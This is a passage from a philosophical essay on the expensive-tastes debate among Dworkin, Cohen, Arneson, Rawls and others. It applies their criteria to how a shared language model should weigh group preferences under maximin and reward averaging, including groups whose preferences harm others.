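The thesis objects that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. A taste is "expensive" only in resources, and somebody who thinks welfare is what matters will see that Louis has less of it than others and give him the extra resources. The objection has some force, because premise 5 is a judgement about a case and Dworkin does not derive it from anything more basic. But the complaint against Louis doesn't depend on counting resources, because the other 99 people have also lost welfare through something he did. A believer in equal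 welfare has to say that they have no complaint as long as his welfare has fallen to the same level as theirs. The argument will not persuade somebody who is willing to say that, but it should trouble anyone who had accepted equality of welfare without considering a case like Louis's.

Dworkin's reason for refusing Louis does not depend on Louis having deliberately chosen his taste. Another of Dworkin's characters, Jude, starts with very modest desires, reads Hemingway, and comes to want to watch bullfights in Spain. He now needs more money than he used to, though still less than other people need for the same welfare. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, observes that Dworkin's approach ignores how Jude came by his tastes and provides no reason to give him less than anybody else. Cohen, like Arneson, would give choice a much larger role, and would refuse Louis because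 he chose his taste.

### Why a better account of welfare doesn't help

Most of Dworkin's paper tries to show that a defender of equal welfare cannot answer the Louis case by adopting a less crude idea of what welfare is.

Suppose first that welfare is success in getting what one wants. People also want society to treat others in certain ways, and a bigot may be so unhappy to see another race do well that only extra goods for himself would make up for it. Almost everyone would refuse him those goods. Dworkin argued that the reason to refuse is that a correct view of equality condemns the bigot's preference, not that he is insincere or wicked. He thought the same reason excludes every political preference that conflicts with equality, including those of decent people with mistaken theories.

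People also have wants about the world at large. Dworkin imagines Charles, who thinks the world goes worse whenever a species disappears and cares about little else. His community decides to build a useful dam that will wipe out the snail darter, a small fish. Only a vast sum of public money, which he could spend on lobbying, would bring Charles back to the general level of success. Equality doesn't seem to require the payment, even though Charles never set out to acquire his conviction.

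The remaining wants are about one's own life. Some people choose modest goals because it matters to them to succeed, and others choose nearly impossible goals because they value the challenge. Making them equally successful would mean taking resources from people with modest goals and giving them to people with ambitious ones. It would also make people equal in something that they don't value equally. Dworkin made the same point about enjoyment. Two scholars may both love creative work, but one will give up far more social pleasure for it than the other. If society makes them equal in enjoyment, it may leave them unequal in what they care about more.

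The remaining candidate is overall success, meaning the value people find in their lives as a whole. Dworkin's example is Jack and Jill, who have the same health, resources and day-to-day enjoyment. Jack thinks any busy, engaged life is full of value. Jill thinks most such lives are failures, including her own. She rates her life lower than Jack rates his, but this hardly seems a reason to take money from Jack.

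Perhaps Jack and Jill are using different scales, and each should instead compare their life with the best and worst lives they can imagine. Suppose Jack puts his life far above the worst and far below the best, while Jill puts hers close to both. Jack is then worse off if officials measure from the best life, but Jill is worse off if they measure from the worst. The direction of the transfer depends on which question the officials ask, and Dworkin thought neither was right, because the answers reveal a difference in beliefs about lives and not in the lives themselves.

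Dworkin proposed a better comparison, in which a life is less successful if the person living it has more to *reasonably* regret. People can reasonably regret lacking normal powers or the resources they are entitled to, but not failing to live as long as Methuselah or missing the life that an unfairly large share of the world's wealth would have bought. The comparison therefore requires deciding what people are entitled to before measuring their success. If the answer is an equal share of resources, and officials then take from Jack to raise Jill's success, Jack ends up with less than the equal share on which the officials based their measure.

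A defender might try to explain "reasonable" without an independent theory of fair shares by saying that Jack can't reasonably regret lacking a share so large that he would then have less to reasonably regret than other people. But this test never produces an answer, because each comparison depends on another. Jack must compare his life with the one he would lead if he had as much reasonable regret as everyone else. He can imagine that he has a million dollars more and the others a million less, but he can't tell whether this is the right comparison until he knows how much regret would be reasonable in that situation, and for that he needs yet another distribution to compare it with.

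Dworkin conceded that he could not rule out that someone would find a measure of overall success that avoids this. The argument also depends on the judgement that Jill isn't really worse off than Jack, which the thesis disputes. Even if equal welfare needs an independent idea of fair shares, Cohen sees no reason why fair shares couldn't be the ones that give people equal opportunities for welfare. Dworkin's argument shows that "make people equally well off by their own lights" is incomplete, but not that an equal division of resources is the way to complete it.

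### Expensive tastes and disabilities

Blind people may need more resources than others to reach the same welfare, as Louis does, and most people think that blind people should get more. Equality of welfare treats the two cases alike. Dworkin considered compromises, such as equalising welfare but ignoring differences that come from tastes, or correcting only the differences that come from disabilities. Either would give the right verdicts, but both need a reason to treat tastes and disabilities differently. A shortfall in welfare can't be that reason, because it is present in both cases.

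Cohen illustrates the difference with a man with paralysed legs who needs an expensive wheelchair. Egalitarians would want to give him one without first asking how unhappy he was. They would also give one to Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. So low welfare is not necessary for a claim to compensation, and if Dworkin is right about Louis, it isn't sufficient either.

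It doesn't follow that welfare is irrelevant. Cohen's man also has something wrong with his arms. He can move them better than most people can, but afterwards he suffers severe pain, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Egalitarians would surely want him to have the medicine because of the pain, not because he lacks any ability.

Dworkin's own theory, equality of resources, counts a person's physical and mental powers among their resources. It bases compensation on the insurance people would have bought against lacking those powers. Brown and Green (2007), in *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, ask why people should be able to insure against blindness but not against a taste for plovers' eggs. Part of Dworkin's answer, as Cohen reports it, is that a craving can count as a handicap if its owner wishes to be rid of it, but a taste that its owner endorses does not.

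### Rawls and responsibility for ends

Rawls replied to Arrow in "Social Unity and Primary Goods" (in Sen and Williams, eds., *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982). In his version of the example, one person is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls agreed that equal incomes would leave them unequally satisfied, but denied that this was an objection.

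Rawls's theory compares people by their shares of primary goods, which are things citizens need whatever their plans in life, rather than by their satisfaction. He listed the basic liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers that go with positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. In its simplest form, the difference principle applies only to income and wealth, and requires institutions that make the lifetime prospects of the least advantaged in these as good as possible. The least advantaged are the people with the smallest share of primary goods, so someone with a good income who is miserable without claret isn't one of them.

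Rawls argued that anyone who objects that this is unfair to the wine lover would have to show that it is unreasonable to hold people responsible for their preferences. The objection seems to treat citizens as "passive carriers of desires". He thought that people with cheaper tastes have presumably adjusted their wants to what they could expect to have, and that it would be unfair to give them less to spare others the results of poor foresight or self-discipline. On his view, society is responsible for providing fair shares, and citizens are responsible for fitting their aims to those shares. The strength of a desire gives nobody a claim on resources, just as the strength of a religious conviction gives nobody a claim to suppress other religions.

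Rawls said that this was plausible only if people can revise their aims, there is a workable public standard for comparing their positions, and citizens at least implicitly see themselves as capable of taking responsibility. Cohen found this view of people hard to reconcile with what Rawls had written about effort. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls declined to reward hard work, because natural ability influences how hard people try and nobody can separate its influence from their own merit. Cohen asked why people who are partly responsible for their effort should get no reward for it, when people who are partly responsible for their tastes must bear the full penalty.

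The haemophiliac remains a problem for Rawls, who put special medical needs aside and assumed that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range. He hoped that legislators could settle what society owes people for ordinary illness, and that the solution might then extend to harder cases. He wrote that if no solution could be worked out even for ordinary illness, the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned.

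A rule that maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied is therefore not Rawls's principle. In their introduction to the collection, Sen and Williams note that economists commonly interpret the difference principle in terms of utility. Rawls called this interpretation "a serious misunderstanding from a philosophical standpoint", though he allowed that it need not matter in economic theory if a measure of primary goods has the right formal properties. A group's reward measures satisfaction, which Rawls declined to compare. The maximin objective shares the form of the difference principle, but anyone who cites Rawls to support it relies on a reading he rejected.

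### From equal welfare to maximin

Dworkin aimed his argument at equality of welfare and explicitly set aside the view that inequalities are acceptable when they help the worst-off group. Whether the argument also works against maximin over welfare depends on what there is to distribute.

In Louis's society, the two rules agree. A transfer from the others can always raise the person with the lowest welfare, so maximin requires transfers until everyone's welfare is equal. Louis again gets 48 units and everyone's welfare is 9.6. The numbered argument needs only small changes. Premise 1 becomes the claim that maximin requires society to raise whoever has the lowest welfare, whatever the reason, as long as a transfer can do so. Premise 2 becomes the claim that Louis has the lowest welfare because of his taste. The payment still comes from people who have done nothing to owe it, and if equality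 does not give Louis a claim to it, it is hard to see why having the lowest welfare would.

The rules give different results when Louis can't be brought up to the level of the others. Suppose that claret can raise his welfare to 6 at most, and that this takes 30 units. Equality of welfare then brings everyone else down to 6 as well and leaves 376 units unused. Maximin gives Louis his 30 units and allows the others to divide the remaining 970, which leximin requires. They end up with about 9.8 each, so each loses about 0.2 instead of 4. The objection is much weaker here because maximin permits inequalities that don't make the worst-off person any worse off.

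Dworkin's argument is also weaker against maximin when someone else is worse off than the person with expensive tastes. If a champagne lover has a welfare of 5 and a chronically ill person has 2, equality of welfare counts both shortfalls, but maximin gives no reason to compensate the champagne lover until the ill person's welfare reaches 5.

Louis draws on goods that people can divide, so the loss from his taste is spread over 99 others, and whatever he can't use is left for them. Groups A and B get little of this relief because they share a model with C, and its style can't be divided. Every member of A and B bears the full loss from style z, and nothing is left over for them. If the model could answer each group in a different style, every group would reach its ceiling, and the objection would be much weaker.

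Maximin also faces the problem of Jack and Jill, because it has to identify who is worst off. Arrow noted that it needs less information than adding up utilities does, because it only has to rank people's levels of satisfaction, not compare the sizes of their gains. But that ranking is in doubt for Jack and Jill, and for separately fitted reward models. Arrow also saw that a correct ranking may well put someone who can get little pleasure from anything at the bottom. That person, like C, would then become the "touchstone of distribution policy" even though extra income does little for them.

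The closest match to C in Dworkin's paper is Charles, because a community either builds a dam or doesn't, and everyone has to live with the result. Dworkin thought that equality gives Charles an equal vote and an equal chance to persuade the officials. He added that perhaps the officials should also weigh the intensity of Charles's disappointment, and the community should defer to him at least once in a long series of such decisions. But if the community had to keep Charles as successful as everyone else, his opinions would probably count for far more than political equality allows.

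## When people should bear the cost of their tastes

Dworkin would refuse to compensate people for any taste they are content to have, whether they cultivated it, as Louis did, or grew up with it. His egalitarian critics mostly agree with him about Louis but disagree about people who did not choose their tastes. This disagreement matters for a shared model because few users deliberately cultivate tastes that are hard to satisfy. If an unchosen taste gives its holder a claim to compensation, a group whose best achievable score is low may deserve some of the weight that maximin gives it.

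### Equal opportunity for welfare

In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) proposed equalising people's opportunities for welfare instead of welfare itself. He defined welfare as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences people would have if they thought carefully and knew the relevant facts. In his account, each person enters adulthood facing a tree of possible lives, and each path has an expected amount of welfare. Opportunities are equal when everyone's best path offers the same amount, everyone's second-best path does too, and so on, with allowances for people who are worse at spotting good options or sticking to them. Arneson accepts any inequality that then arises from voluntary choices.

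Two people with equal prospects might gamble against each other for high stakes. One might devote herself to saving whales while the other looks after his own interests, or one might cultivate an expensive taste. In each case one person ends up with less welfare, and Arneson thinks the other owes them nothing, even if neither did anything wrong. He thinks it fitting that people bear the foreseeable consequences of their choices.

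People who defend equal resources often say that we are all responsible for our preferences. Arneson replies that this is always false if it means that a person's preferences arose entirely from things within their control. It may be true if it means that people could now change their preferences with some effort or expense. Even then, society could owe people enough help to become as satisfied as everyone else if they adapt their preferences as far as is appropriate.

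On this view, Louis gets nothing because of something he did. The view's main weakness is the amount of information it needs. Arneson concedes that any real agency would be "staggeringly ignorant" of the opportunities people have had, and that citizens would not trust a government to collect the missing facts. He would accept equal shares of resources as a rough proxy. In a 1995 postscript, he also corrected his claim that, under equal opportunity, all remaining inequality is within people's control. Lightning may strike one of two people who had identical prospects and both chose prudently.

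### Tastes that happen to be expensive

Cohen thinks whether people should bear the cost of their tastes depends on whether those tastes come from choice or luck, and he counts shortfalls of both welfare and resources as disadvantages. In his example, Paul loves photography and Fred loves fishing. Fred can easily afford his hobby but Paul can't, which makes Paul's life a lot less pleasant. Under Dworkin's theory Paul has no complaint, because he could go fishing as cheaply as Fred does. Cohen thinks equality requires a subsidy for Paul's photography, much as communities already subsidise leisure facilities, because Paul can't help hating fishing. He makes the same point about people who feel the cold badly. They need thick sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as others, which makes warmth an expensive taste by Dworkin's definition.

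Someone who loves obscure music is usually glad to love it and regrets only that it costs so much to hear. Cohen therefore holds that it can be bad luck that a taste is expensive even when it isn't bad luck to have the taste. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, illustrates this with Steve and Harry, who have £10 each. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a £10 steak, and Harry gets 10 units from a £2 hamburger, so Harry can get 50 units from his money while Steve can get only 10. Steve cultivated his taste deliberately, but steak also cost £2 at the time and he had no reason to expect the price to rise. He is therefore responsible for liking steak but not for steak being expensive. Cohen's considered view is that only responsibility for the expense counts against Steve.

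The philosopher T. M. Scanlon raised a harder case, in which someone's religion fills them with guilt. It would be odd to compensate them for the guilt, even though their welfare is low and they may never have chosen their faith, since religion usually comes with upbringing. Cohen responded by narrowing his principle to disadvantages that people did not choose *and* would choose to be without. The guilty believer thinks the guilt is deserved and wouldn't choose to lose it. A poor or disabled believer who has to make a pilgrimage can still ask for help with the fare, because the difficulty of paying isn't part of the journey's religious purpose. If a religion required a monument precisely because monuments are expensive, the believer would have no claim to help with the cost.

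In a 2004 essay, "Expensive Taste Rides Again", Cohen gave up the view that people must always pay for expensive tastes they choose. As Knight explains, Cohen now distinguished brute tastes from judgmental ones. A brute taste, such as Cohen's own liking for Diet Coke, involves no judgement that its object is valuable. A judgmental taste rests on such a judgement, as a love of serious theatre usually does. Cohen thought it unreasonable to expect people to turn away from what they believe is valuable, so he would compensate them for an expensive judgmental taste even if they chose to develop it. He still seems to have wanted to deny compensation to people who like something because it is expensive, or who gamble that they will be able to afford it.

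This revision makes Louis's claim hard to refuse, because he cultivates his palate believing it will make his life better. Dworkin thought that cultivating the taste deliberately made Louis's claim weaker than that of someone who tries an expensive pleasure on a whim and gets hooked.

### Calling one's own convictions bad luck

Dworkin answered Cohen's original criticism in his book *Sovereign Virtue*. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, explains that the answer depends on separating causal responsibility, which concerns what brought a taste about, from consequential responsibility, which concerns who should bear its costs. Cohen infers the second from the first, so he concludes that Paul need not bear the cost of a taste he did not bring about. Dworkin rejects this inference because he thinks people take responsibility for tastes that express their convictions about how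 to live, however they came by them. He finds it bizarre that someone would ask for compensation for the bad luck of concluding that Mozart is more interesting than hip-hop. As with cravings, he makes an exception for tastes that people disown, such as an aversion to tap water they would rather not have.

Clayton offers a version of this reply that doesn't mention responsibility. On this version, people can say that a taste makes them worse off than someone else only if they would prefer to have the other person's taste. Suppose David and Michael both want to play football. Michael then acquires a taste for cricket, which costs more, and his welfare falls. He is delighted with the change and considers his life more successful than David's. It is hard to see why David should give him money, and this is awkward for anyone who thinks an unchosen loss of welfare is enough to justify a claim to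 compensation.

The case is less awkward for someone who asks only that their taste cost less. Arneson imagines two poor native tribes that receive the same government subsidy. One tribe's ceremonies need peyote, and the other's need a drink made from a different cactus. When the price of peyote rises sharply, members of the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without wishing they had the other tribe's ceremonies.

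Dworkin replies that other people's preferences help determine what is fair for each person to have. If photography is expensive because few people want cameras, Paul has to take this into account when he decides how to live, and can't count the expense as a lack of resources. Cohen finds this hard to reconcile with Dworkin's view that people have a claim to redress if nobody will pay for the work they would enjoy doing, since that also depends on other people's tastes. Cohen sees no reason why low demand should give someone a claim when it deprives them of a satisfying job but not a satisfying hobby.

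He also thinks Dworkin's exception for disowned tastes is too narrow. Some people with a strong craving never reflect on it enough to disown it, and refusing them help for that reason would be unfair.

### Whether the luck view collapses into equality of welfare

Dworkin also argued that his critics' view turns into the equality of welfare they had all rejected. Louis chose to cultivate his palate because of a deeper conviction about what makes a life good, and he did not choose that conviction. Everyone's tastes depend in this way on something they did not choose, so if only chosen tastes go uncompensated, every taste qualifies for compensation, including Louis's taste for claret.

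The argument assumes that people are responsible for a choice only if they also chose the convictions behind it. Arneson accepts the conclusion under hard determinism, the theory that everything we do has prior causes and that this rules out responsibility. On most other theories of free will, Louis can be responsible for training his palate even though he never chose the beliefs that moved him to do so. Cohen treats responsibility as a matter of degree, so that the more relevant information people had when they chose, the less they can complain about the result. He admits that this may deeply involve political philosophy in the free will problem, but says that is no reason to abandon the argument. Dworkin's charge therefore succeeds only against those with a very demanding view of responsibility.

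Knight reaches a similar conclusion about Cohen's revised view by asking which tastes would still go uncompensated under it. Only tastes that are both chosen and brute, meaning not based on a judgment that their object is valuable, would qualify.

- If a hypnotist gave him the taste, or a bartender served him the drink by mistake, he did not choose it.
- If he set out to acquire the taste, he must have seen some value in doing so, and the taste is judgmental.
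- If he took a sip out of curiosity, or because he lets dice make his decisions, he could have avoided the taste only by going against his own view of how to act. Cohen thinks it unreasonable to ask this of people who value the taste itself, so it should be equally unreasonable here.
- If he drank on pure impulse, with no thought of acting differently, he was hardly responsible.

The only other candidate is a taste that its holder could drop without sacrifice but refuses to, and even that refusal probably reflects a value judgement. Knight concludes that the revised view either draws an arbitrary line or comes very close to equality of welfare. This seems right, but it does not refute Cohen's earlier view. Knight suggests keeping that earlier view and allowing that a strong conviction may reduce people's responsibility for the tastes it leads them to develop. Whether it does in a given case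 may depend on what they knew about the costs, how others with similar convictions behaved, and which theory of free will is true.

### Urgent and peripheral interests

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, judged a claim by the thing a person wants, and gave little importance to how they came to want it. A standard for comparing claims is subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people concerned, and objective otherwise. He thought we appear to use an objective one. For example, someone may be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Other people still have a stronger reason to help him eat than to help him build, even if he thinks the monument is just as important and both kinds of help required the same sacrifice from them.

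People may develop an intense interest by deciding to take up an activity, or almost without noticing, through chance encounters. Scanlon thought this difference did not affect the strength of their claim to have the interest satisfied. On his account, choice seems relevant only because an interest that people can choose to develop is one they might never have had, which shows that it is peripheral to a human life. People have only a weak claim to help with peripheral interests, even ones they did not choose, so Paul would get little help with his photography.

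Cohen disagrees that the origins of an interest are irrelevant. Suppose that two people have the same expensive interest and can't get rid of it. One took it up knowing how expensive it would be, and the other acquired it without knowing. Cohen thinks we might help the first out of charity, but the second has a stronger claim in justice. He also gives religion as an example of an interest that not everybody has but that gives people urgent claims. Scanlon had suggested that religion, or something like it, is central to anyone's life, but it is hard to say what that something is. If it is whatever matters most to a person, the standard is subjective again. Scanlon acknowledged that the reasons for using an objective standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular.

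### Four groups who share a model

Four versions of group C show how these criteria differ: speakers of a minority language, a religious community with rules about food and speech, people who need plain wording because of a disability, and enthusiasts for an elaborate private style of prose. In all four cases, C's rewards for styles x, y and z are 1, 2 and 3, so maximin picks z. The criteria separate the cases as follows.

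| Criterion | Minority language | Religious rules | Plain wording | Elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity for welfare | Claim, unless switching language is easy | Claim for people born into the faith, perhaps not for converts | Claim, if the disability lowers their prospects | Claim only if they did not cultivate the taste |
| Choice and luck | Claim | Claim, except for burdens they would choose to keep | Claim, even if they are content | Claim only if they are not responsible for the expense |
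| Cohen's later view | Claim | Same as above | Claim | Claim if they judge the style valuable |
| Dworkin's endorsement test | Claim if they cannot read the majority language | No claim | Claim | No claim |
| Urgency | Claim where the content matters | Claim for central observances | Claim | Very weak claim |

People who need plain wording because of a disability have a claim under every criterion, though for different reasons. Dworkin counts the disability as a missing resource. If the test is opportunity for welfare, the disability matters only because it makes their lives go worse, so a cheerful reader might seem to lose that claim. But Arneson later said he had meant an objective conception of welfare, which doesn't depend entirely on how satisfied a person is.

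The criteria differ most on the religious community. Its members endorse their rules, so Dworkin would expect them to accept the inconvenience as part of living by their convictions. Cohen would ask whether they value the inconvenience. A fast is meant to be hard, and a model need not make it easier. But checking every recipe for forbidden ingredients is usually a nuisance rather than an act of devotion, so they could reasonably ask for recipes they can cook.

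The expensive-tastes objection is mainly about the enthusiasts. On Cohen's later view, they have a claim even if they taught themselves to need ornate prose, because they think it is better than ordinary prose. Anyone who finds this absurd has reason to prefer one of the other criteria.

A developer could not apply any of these criteria using comparisons of responses alone. People who need short sentences and people who merely like them may make identical choices, so an algorithm that clusters annotators by their choices would group them together. To apply Arneson's criterion, the developer would need to know how each annotator acquired a preference and how hard it would be for them to change it. Cohen's criterion would also require knowing whether they could have foreseen the expense and whether they would choose to be rid of the burden. For Dworkin's test, which needs less information,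 the developer could ask annotators whether they can understand the alternative response and whether they would rather not have the preference.

Applying the urgency criterion requires no facts about anyone's past, but someone has to rank human interests and defend the ranking to people who disagree with it. The criterion also suits a language model better than the others in one respect, because a developer can apply it to requests instead of groups. For example, someone who likes ornate prose has an urgent interest in understanding the dose of a medicine and a peripheral interest in the wording of a birthday poem.

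Even if C has a good claim, the developer doesn't necessarily have to choose style z. These criteria determine who has a claim, but not how much other people must give up to meet it. Arneson worried about people whose bad luck no amount of help could fully offset. Trying to give everyone equal prospects would direct all available resources to them, yet they would still be very badly off and everyone else would be scarcely better off. He concluded that equality is one value among several and should sometimes be outweighed. If C's members need plain wording because of a disability, they have a much better claim than the enthusiasts do, but A and B still lose 52 units of reward for every unit that C gains.

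### Expense depends on what other people want

The price of Louis's claret depends partly on how many other people want it. Kaplow notes that high demand can raise the price of something scarce, or lower it where producers can make large quantities more cheaply. Fishing may be cheap for Fred because millions of people buy fishing rods. Arneson gives the example of a proposal for equalising resources under which everyone would own an equal share of everyone else's talents. A gifted person's wish to control her own time would then be an expensive taste, though not an extravagant one, because she would have to buy that time back at a price raised by other people's demand for her work.

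How expensive a taste is depends more on other people's preferences when everyone shares one policy. Someone has to grow and bottle claret whatever other people drink, but a response style may take no more resources to produce than any other. In that case, a taste for the style is expensive only because other users have to give up responses they would have preferred.

Suppose that 95% of users belong to group M and 5% to group N, and that the model can use either of two styles. Style p gives each member of M a reward of 9 and each member of N a reward of 3, while style q gives members of M 3 and members of N 9. The two groups are equally easy to please. But among 100 users, moving from p to q lowers the total reward of M's 95 members by 570 and raises that of N's five members by 30, so M loses 19 units for each unit that N gains. N's taste is expensive only because few people share it, and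 M's would be the expensive one if the groups swapped sizes.

If group C, by contrast, made up 95% of the population, the others would lose much less in total under style z, but C would still never get more than 3. Maximin also treats C and N differently. Between M and N, it uses each style half the time, and both groups get 6. N has half the weight and a leverage of 10, which is a lot for 5% of the population, but it doesn't control the outcome as C does. The case for calling a taste expensive is therefore much weaker when the only evidence is the total loss to a large majority.

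A taste can also be expensive because the reference model rarely satisfies it. Suppose the developer trains on one group's feedback alone with $\beta = 1$, and there are two possible styles. If the reference model uses the group's favourite style 40% of the time, the group has to prefer it by only 0.4 units of reward for the trained policy to use it half the time. If the reference model uses that style 1% of the time, the group has to prefer it by 4.6 units. The second group's favourite style is no more elaborate than the first's, but it was rare in the text and worked examples that shaped the reference model. Speakers of a minority language will often be in this position.

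Cohen would count this as bad luck that deserves compensation, since the group had no control over what made its taste expensive. Dworkin's reply, that other people's preferences help determine what is fair, may apply to M's losses. It is harder to apply to the reference model, whose behavior depends partly on which data the developer collected. With different data, the same taste might not be expensive, even if no one's preferences changed.

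Dworkin and Rawls both expect people to satisfy their tastes from a fair share of resources. Louis has his 10 units and may spend them all on claret. Members of N have no such budget, because no portion of the model's responses belongs to them. If the developer trains on the population average, and we ignore any penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best policy uses style p every time. N can't give up something else to get a little of style q. Dworkin's argument can justify refusing N more than its fair share of a shared policy only after someone has worked out what that share is.

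## Harmful preferences and constraints that exclude them

The members of N, the 5% of users who wanted a style that the other 95% disliked, had nothing against the majority. The majority's losses were a side effect of sharing one model. Other preferences can be satisfied only if someone else loses. A group may enjoy another group's humiliation, or want something it can get only by cheating people. Maximin gives these groups the same protection as any other, because it compares only levels of reward, not what produces them.

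### Unusual preferences and harmful ones

A preference is unusual if few people share it, and harmful if satisfying it wrongfully harms others or requires doing so. A taste for ornate prose is unusual but harmless, while contempt for a minority can be harmful and very common.

Whether a preference is about one's own life or about how other people fare doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Many people want their neighbours' children to do well at school, while a swindler may want money only for himself and bear his victims no ill will.

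A group's preference is about other people if the group would mind a change in what others receive, even when its own responses stayed the same. A group that wants other people to hear insults or sermons would mind, but enthusiasts for ornate prose wouldn't. If the model could answer each group in its own style, the enthusiasts would no longer burden anyone, but the group that wants others insulted or lectured would still be dissatisfied. Developers can't use ordinary preference data to distinguish these two kinds of group, because annotators choose between two responses without saying who should receive them.

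### A group that enjoys another's humiliation

Suppose C's members enjoy seeing B humiliated. Style x now treats everyone with respect, y includes occasional sneers at B, and z demeans B openly. The rewards are the same as before, except that B's reward for z falls from 3 to 0.

| Style | A (70%) | B (25%) | C (5%) | Population average | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8.1 | 1 |
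| y | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5.8 | 2 |
| z | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 | 0 |

Used alone, z is now the worst style by the maximin standard, but the best maximin policy mixes styles, using y for 43% of responses and z for 57%. This leaves B and C both at 2.57. Maximin limits the harm to B, but only once B is as badly off as the people who enjoy its humiliation.

Training on the population average selects x, but it dilutes C's preference for z without excluding it. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, C's enjoyment of z still raises the odds of z relative to x, by about 11% when $\beta = 1$ and by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta = 0.1$.

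Dilution also works only when few people enjoy the harm. Suppose that 95% of users get a reward of 7 from respectful responses and 7.1 from responses that mock the other 5%, whose own reward falls from 7 to 5.2. The average rises from 7 to 7.005, so averaging selects the mockery. Maximin rejects it because the lowest reward falls. Averaging is therefore more dangerous than maximin when a majority mildly enjoys harming a minority, but less dangerous when a small group enjoys little besides harming others.

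The legal scholar Howard Chang reviews the philosophical debate about such cases in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). The utilitarian R. M. Hare conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews should prevail if it were intense enough to outweigh their suffering, but thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense. Chang replies that the desire need not be extraordinary, because at any given intensity, the persecutors' combined desires would outweigh the victims' suffering if the ratio of persecutors to victims were large enough.

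### Grounds for refusing to count a preference

In his 1982 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi adjusted people's preferences in two ways before adding them up. He first replaced the preferences people show in their behaviour with those they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. He then excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even those people would keep after careful thought. He argued that utilitarians help others out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. In Harsanyi's view, the spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". C's members would therefore keep their claim to accurate medical advice and lose only their claim to B's humiliation.

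In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) excluded satisfactions because of what they require, whereas Harsanyi excluded them because of the motive behind them. People agree to a principle of equal liberty before they know their own particular aims, and so agree in advance not to press claims that violate it. Somebody who later finds that he enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment. Interests that require injustice "have no value", so there is nothing to weigh against the victims' losses. This also covers the swindler, who feels no malice and might escape Harsanyi's list. Principles of right limit which satisfactions count before the position of the worst off is considered, and this order is relevant to anyone who models worst-group training on Rawls.

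Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion, which covers external preferences. He called a preference personal if it concerns what its holder gets, and external if it concerns what other people get. In an example of his that Chang quotes, a white applicant favours a law school that excludes black students. His preference is personal if he holds it because the exclusion improves his own chances, and external if he holds it because he despises black people.

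Dworkin's argument, which he restated in the 1981 essay *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, starts from the idea that people find utilitarianism attractive because it weighs everyone's preferences on the same scale. A constitution that counted one woman's preferences double would lose that appeal. Suppose instead that the constitution treats everyone alike, but many citizens adore a woman named Sarah and strongly want her preferences to count double. If their wish counts, Sarah gets a larger share than she otherwise would, and the constitution is no longer neutral in practice. A Nazi's wish that Jews should have fewer of their preferences satisfied raises the same problem in a vicious form. Officials who hold that nobody's preferences matter less than anyone else's can't also work to fulfil a preference that some people's should matter less.

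The argument also applies to maximin. A developer who protects the worst-off group because every group matters equally has the same reason to ignore C's wish for B to do badly.

Robert Goodin, a political theorist whose proposal Chang develops, called the removal of such preferences "laundering". He distinguished input filters, which keep certain preferences out of the calculation, from output filters such as legal rights, which block certain results however much people want them. Goodin favoured input filters, because a government that weighs a wish to degrade someone insults that person even if the wish is outweighed. He also tried to justify laundering by appealing to people's own preferences. Some people wish they didn't have a certain desire, and many would give up meddling in others' lives if others stopped meddling in theirs. He argued that even the sadist depends on a society that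 respects human dignity, since humiliating a person would otherwise be no more satisfying than kicking a dog. This last argument is ingenious but unconvincing, because a sadist may need his victim to have dignity in other people's eyes without wanting the law to protect it.

### Objections to exclusion

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them, and so denies them equal concern. Chang adds that a utilitarian can think the Nazi's theory is false and still count his disappointment without contradiction. However, the right policy would then depend partly on how popular a false theory is, which is a strange result for anyone who rejects the theory.

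Dworkin's exclusion also covers too much, including affection for friends and the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling. Chang points out that if this satisfaction counts for nothing, a planner has a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would ignore people's moral views only where they concern what others get, and respect them where they shape a person's own life. This seems the better rule for a language model. It would count a vegetarian's wish for recipes without meat but ignore her wish that nobody receive meat recipes.

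Many preferences are partly about a person's own life and partly about how others should live. Dworkin gives the example of people who object to pornographic billboards. Some condemn those who look at pornography, some want sex to have a different place in their own lives, and many feel both. Counting the whole objection would include the condemnation, but ignoring it would be unfair to the objectors' legitimate ambitions for their own lives. Similarly, when a religious annotator rejects a blasphemous joke, she may be expressing what she wants to read, what she thinks anyone should be able to read, or both, but the data show only that she rejected it.

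A harder problem is who decides what is harmful. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed respecting only legitimate interests, but Harsanyi noted that Nelson gave no clear formal criterion for them. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of such interests would be a major step forward, but left the problem for another occasion. His own list of preferences to exclude contains resentment, which a group with a long history of mistreatment may well feel, and officials could use that exclusion to dismiss the group's complaints. A majority may also call a way of life harmful merely because it disapproves of it. Dworkin wanted to prevent this with a right to moral independence, under which nobody may suffer a disadvantage just because others think their way of living ignoble or wrong. A vote on which preferences are harmful would let external preferences back in, because voters could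 define harm by what they disapprove of.

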